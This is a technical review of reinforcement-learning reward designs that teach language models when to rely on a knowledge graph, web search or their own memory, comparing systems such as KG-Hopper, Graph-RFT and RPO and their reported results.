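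The worked examples also encourage searching. In one, the model writes that it has no specific knowledge of Utah's time zone, searches for Utah and finds Mountain Time. A model with 7 or 30 billion parameters almost certainly knows this already, so the search was probably unnecessary. KG-Reasoner's prompt tells the model to search for uncertain knowledge "if necessary", but the training rewards a search whether or not the model needs one.

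Both systems partly limit this by dropping easy questions after the first round of training. They do so for efficiency, since the model learns little from groups with nearly equal rewards, but the filtering also removes many of the questions the model can probably answer from memory.

The bonus doesn't seem to matter much in KG-Hopper. Without it, the average score over the eight question sets fell by only 0.4 points, and the score on one set rose. Wang and Yu explain that the model already learns to search from the worked examples. The reward for right answers may also be enough to make the model search. *SAAS* (2026), which studies models that search text, found that rewarding only the final answer quickly made searching the default.

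In KG-Reasoner, removing the bonus lowered scores by 1.2 to 3.6 points, but this comparison may be unfair. GPT-4o helped the search program choose entities in the main experiments, and Wang and Yu state that they did not use this help in the other experiments. Yet the full system has the same scores in both sets of experiments. If only the reduced versions ran without GPT-4o, some of the drop comes from its absence.

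Neither paper tests a graph with deleted or false facts. Wang and Yu acknowledge in *KG-Reasoner* that the method doesn't directly address gaps and errors in the graph. An introductory example in *KG-Hopper* involves a missing fact, the official flower of an area hit by a tropical storm, but the experiments don't measure how often the system handles such gaps.

### A judge that relies on its own memory

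KG-Hopper normally uses a small language model to compare each answer with the answer key. Wang and Yu also trained it without a key, using GPT-4o to judge from its own knowledge whether each answer was right. Scores fell by 2.6 to 9.4 points. On CWQ, the result was only 1.5 points better than with no answer reward.

This is unsurprising, since GPT-4o scored 42 percent on CWQ when it answered alone. If the judge's own answer is false, it will reward an attempt that makes the same mistake and may reject a right answer that came from the graph. The model being trained then learns to prefer memory on the questions where the graph could have corrected it. Models trained on similar text probably share many errors, which would make this worse, though the paper doesn't examine which answers GPT-4o misjudged.

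The judge of the reasoning can make the same mistake when the model falls back on memory, because the graph then has nothing to check the claim against. A false triple creates the opposite problem, because reasoning that follows it faithfully can look sound. The answer key limits both errors, since a wrong answer still loses a full point. The key also contributes more to the scores. In Wang and Yu's results, removing the answer reward lowers scores by 3.3 to 9.8 points, while removing the reasoning reward lowers them by at most 3.1, although they write that removing the reasoning reward does the most damage on most question sets.

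### A penalty for leaving the graph too early

Graph-RFT first writes a plan that splits the question into steps. Asked which of Nate Robinson's teams has a mascot named Rocky, it found in the graph that Rocky belongs to the Denver Nuggets. The graph had no team for Robinson, so the model searched the web, found the Nuggets on a list of his teams, and chose them as the answer.

Song and colleagues define the reward by cases:

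- A reply in the correct format gets the F1 of its answer, or 0.1 if that is higher.
- A badly formatted reply gets 0.1 if the right answer appeared in what it retrieved from the graph or the web.
- The reward is −0.1 if the web results contained the answer although the graph was complete, or didn't contain it although the graph was incomplete.
- Otherwise the reward is 0.

These cases overlap. If the program applies them in the printed order, every well-formatted reply falls under the first rule and can't receive the penalty. A badly formatted reply that found the answer through a needless web search gets 0.1 under the second rule. The program would then never penalize a needless web search. Song and colleagues compare training with and without the penalty, so their code presumably applies it in some other way.

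The penalty also requires knowing whether the graph is complete for each training question. The researchers knew this because they had deleted the triples themselves. A hospital with a real graph wouldn't know, and the obvious way to find out would be to check a sample of questions by hand.

Other parts of the system may account for much of the decision. When a lookup fails, the program returns a message suggesting a web search, much as KARLA's failure token does. The worked examples also follow the desired rule, because Song and colleagues kept only those that avoided the web when the graph was complete and used it successfully when the graph was incomplete. Without these examples, the CWQ score on the damaged graph fell from 67.2 to 46.4, a far larger drop than removing either retrieval reward caused.

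On the same damaged graph, web search added 4.6 points on CWQ and 2.9 on WebQSP, while planning added about 12 on each. Even without web search, Graph-RFT scored 62.6 on CWQ and 83.4 on WebQSP, slightly above Generate-on-Graph with GPT-4.

Graph-RFT searched the web more often when the graph was missing more facts. Song and colleagues treat a web search rate of about 20 percent as ideal when 20 percent of the needed triples are missing. But a question can need several triples, so the share of questions missing at least one triple may be higher than 20 percent. A matching rate also doesn't show that the model searched on the right questions, since a model that picked questions at random could search at the same rate.

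### Rewards that depend on need

The IKEA system reverses KG-Reasoner's incentive. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025), its bonus for a right answer is

*b* × (1 − searches used / maximum searches)

where *b* is a fixed amount. A wrong answer without a search gets no bonus, and a wrong answer after a search gets a separate amount, presumably a small one to encourage searching when memory fails. In the earlier group of four attempts, the right answer from memory would now earn the most. This comes closer to teaching a model when it needs help, but it doesn't teach the model to doubt what it finds.

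A fixed penalty for each search may not be enough, however. *SAAS* found that such penalties didn't set a reliable boundary for when to search, because the model keeps changing during training. *HiPRAG* (2025) instead has a language model check every step for needless and missing searches. This cut the rate of needless searches from over 27 percent to 2.3 percent, but the rate of missing searches was still 29 percent at best.

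Reinforcement learning can also reward the reasoning path that leads to the answer. In Yan, Chen and colleagues' *Explore-on-Graph* (2026), the prompt already contains the subgraph, so the model doesn't decide whether to query. The reward is the answer's F1 plus a bonus for each needed triple that appears in the reasoning. Removing the bonus lowered F1 by 3 points on CWQ and 4 on WebQSP. The model can receive this bonus even when its answer is wrong, whereas *Repair Before Reinforce* (2026) rewards the path only when the answer is right. Under either rule, a model that answers from memory receives less reward than one that also includes the needed triples in its reasoning.

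### Training on cases where the sources differ

Retrieval Preference Optimization (*RPO*; Yan, Liu and Ling, 2025), which was developed for text, trains the choice between sources more directly. The model answers each question once from memory and once with retrieved passages, and training uses only the questions where exactly one of the two answers is right. The model is rewarded for following the passages when the answer that used them is right, and for resisting them when the answer from memory is right.

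After ordinary fine-tuning on such cases, the method trains on pairs of answers instead of groups. For each pair, it minimises

*L* = −ln σ(β(ln *w* − ln *l* ± *d*))

Here σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)), and β sets the strength of the training. The other terms compare the model with a frozen copy of itself:

- *w* is the factor by which the right answer has become more likely.
- *l* is the same factor for the wrong answer.
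- *d* is the average change in the log probability of each token in the retrieved passages.

The sign before *d* is plus if the answer from the passages was right and minus if the answer from memory was right. The loss falls when the right answer or a helpful passage becomes more likely, or when the wrong answer or a misleading passage becomes less likely. If the right answer's probability doubles and the wrong one's halves, ln *w* − ln *l* is 1.39. If each token of a helpful passage becomes 10 percent more likely, *d* adds only about 0.10.

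Yan and colleagues trained on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. With Llama 3 8B, RPO raised accuracy over ordinary retrieval from 41.3 to 51.9 percent on that set and from 59.0 to 65.4 percent on PopQA, which covers obscure subjects. With Llama 2 7B, removing *d* lowered scores by 1.0 to 5.9 points. RPO also made that model somewhat better at resisting bad passages. When all the retrieved passages for PopQA were wrong, it scored 23.5 percent, compared with 18.6 percent without training.

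### What a graph version would need

A graph version would need some questions where the graph is right and the model's memory is wrong, and others where the memory is right and the graph is wrong. WebQSP and CWQ take their answers from the graph itself, so the graph is nearly always right by construction. Retrieval mistakes would produce some cases where the model should trust its memory, but few of them would involve a plausible false triple. An experimenter could add such cases by altering facts in the graph while keeping the true answers in the answer key. In TKFQA's counterfactual training data, the answer key instead follows the altered facts.

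The passage term would also need changing. A retrieved subgraph may contain one false triple and 49 true ones, and lowering the probability of the whole list would penalise all 50. Scoring only the triples on the answer path would be more precise. Raising the probability of a helpful triple could also store its fact in the weights, where it would be out of date once an editor changed the graph. KG-Hopper, Graph-RFT and KARLA avoid this by leaving retrieved text out of the loss.

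RPO also leaves out questions where both answers are wrong, so it doesn't train the model to respond that neither source is good enough. The model will often need to do this when the graph is incomplete.

Finally, training would need to balance cases where the graph is right with cases where the model's memory is right. *ReCon* (2026) trained models on two kinds of conflict, between retrieved passages and between a passage and memory. Under one shared reward, the kind with the stronger training signal dominated and the other improved less. *ReCon* measures the average size of the advantages for each kind and adds more examples of the kind with the weaker signal. The same method could balance the graph and memory cases.

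### Behaviour the model rarely tries

Even a well-designed reward can only strengthen behaviour that occurs during training. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) tested this with small models trained from scratch on a puzzle game. A key usually opens a chest, but occasionally the lock has changed and only a hammer works. After a few failures with the key, a good player should switch to the hammer.

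Reinforcement learning did more than strengthen the familiar choice. For a lock that rarely changes, it lowered the chance of switching after one failure, which is too early, from 22 to 10 percent. It raised the chance of switching after two failures, when switching is the better choice, from 56 to 77 percent. But when the original training games included that switch in at most one of 232 decisions, none of 90 runs learned it, and the switch became even rarer. With four or eight times as much practice, 15 of 20 runs learned it.

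A run had about even odds of learning the switch when the researchers could expect 35 groups to contain at least one successful switch. That number comes from a simple game and may not apply to large models, but the principle suggests counting, before training, how often the model already rejects a false triple and answers correctly.

One of Pham Van and Tran's models kept 8 percent of its right answers when the graph was false. If every attempt had roughly that chance of success, about three in four groups of 16 attempts would contain at least one success. Keeping a right answer despite a false graph may therefore be common enough to reinforce, but training can't reward it if the graph contains no false facts.

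### Who measures the two errors separately

A model that chooses between a knowledge graph and its own memory can make two mistakes. It can fall back on a false memory when the graph has the right answer (wrong fallback), or follow a false fact in the graph when its memory is right (wrong deference). None of the papers on KG-Reasoner, KG-Hopper and Graph-RFT reports separate rates for the two, so either mistake could become more common even as the overall score rises.

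Yan and colleagues come closer with RPO by dividing PopQA questions into four groups, by whether the model's memory and the retrieved text were each right. They report that RPO improved results in both groups where the two conflicted and ordinary fine-tuning helped in neither, though these conflicts are with text rather than a graph.

*MetaRAG* (2026) used an outside judge to identify cases where a model answered before it had enough evidence, and its training reduced them from 35.6 to 30.1 percent. This measure does not show whether the model trusts false evidence.

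*GRACE* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 4,028 questions, each with five versions of a graph. One version is intact, one lacks a triple on the answer path, two contain distractions, and one replaces the true answer with a false one. When the triple is missing, the only accepted reply is that the information is insufficient, so even a true answer from memory counts as wrong. When the graph contains the false answer, that answer counts as right. The test therefore measures whether a model stays with the graph, even when the graph is wrong.

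The experiments also show why rewarding relevant facts isn't enough. Pham and colleagues gave a frozen model extra guidance about which facts mattered. Accuracy rose when the graph supported an answer but fell when the path was broken, because the remaining facts were still relevant. Separately checking whether the facts were sufficient raised accuracy on broken paths from 55 to 68 percent, but the system then abstained too often when there were plausible distractions.

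Pham Van and Tran use graphs of the same kind but score answers against the real world, and they know what each model answers without a graph, so they can measure wrong deference directly. In 267 cases, the graph was false and Llama 3.1 8B's own answer was right. When the model read the graph in the ordinary way, it gave a wrong answer in 20 percent of these cases and abstained in most of the rest. With AdaCAD, which gives the graph more weight the more it changes the model's prediction, the model gave a wrong answer in 70 percent. AdaCAD scored highest of all the methods tested when the graph was correct, so a test with only correct graphs would have favoured it.

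### A reward for knowing what one knows

Pham Van and Tran's own system first has the model write down what it knows as short notes. A small trained network then decides how confidently to present each note. The reward depends on whether the note is true. If *c* is the stated confidence, a true note earns *U*(1 − (1 − *c*)²) and a false one costs λ*c*², where *U* and λ set the stakes. If the note has a probability *p* of being true, the expected reward is

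*pU*(1 − (1 − *c*)²) − (1 − *p*)λ*c*²

The best confidence is the point where a small increase in *c* brings as much expected gain as loss, or *pU*(1 − *c*) = (1 − *p*)λ*c*. Solving for *c* gives

*c* = *pU* / (*pU* + (1 − *p*)λ)

For a useful note, the researchers set *U* = 2 and λ = 1, so a note with an even chance of being true gets a confidence of 2/3. If the note would be unimportant even if true, *U* is 0.25 and the confidence drops to 0.2. Unlike a search bonus, this reward gives the system a reason to estimate how reliable its memory is. A formula gives the best confidence, so the system doesn't have to find it by trial and error.

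In the cases where the models had wrongly deferred, the notes raised Llama's accuracy from 12 to 32 percent and that of Qwen3.5, a larger model, from 8 to 67 percent. Training the network still required labels showing which notes were true, which the researchers took from Wikidata and their record of the altered triples. The gains disappeared on questions where the model lacked the relevant knowledge, because its notes then had nothing reliable to add.
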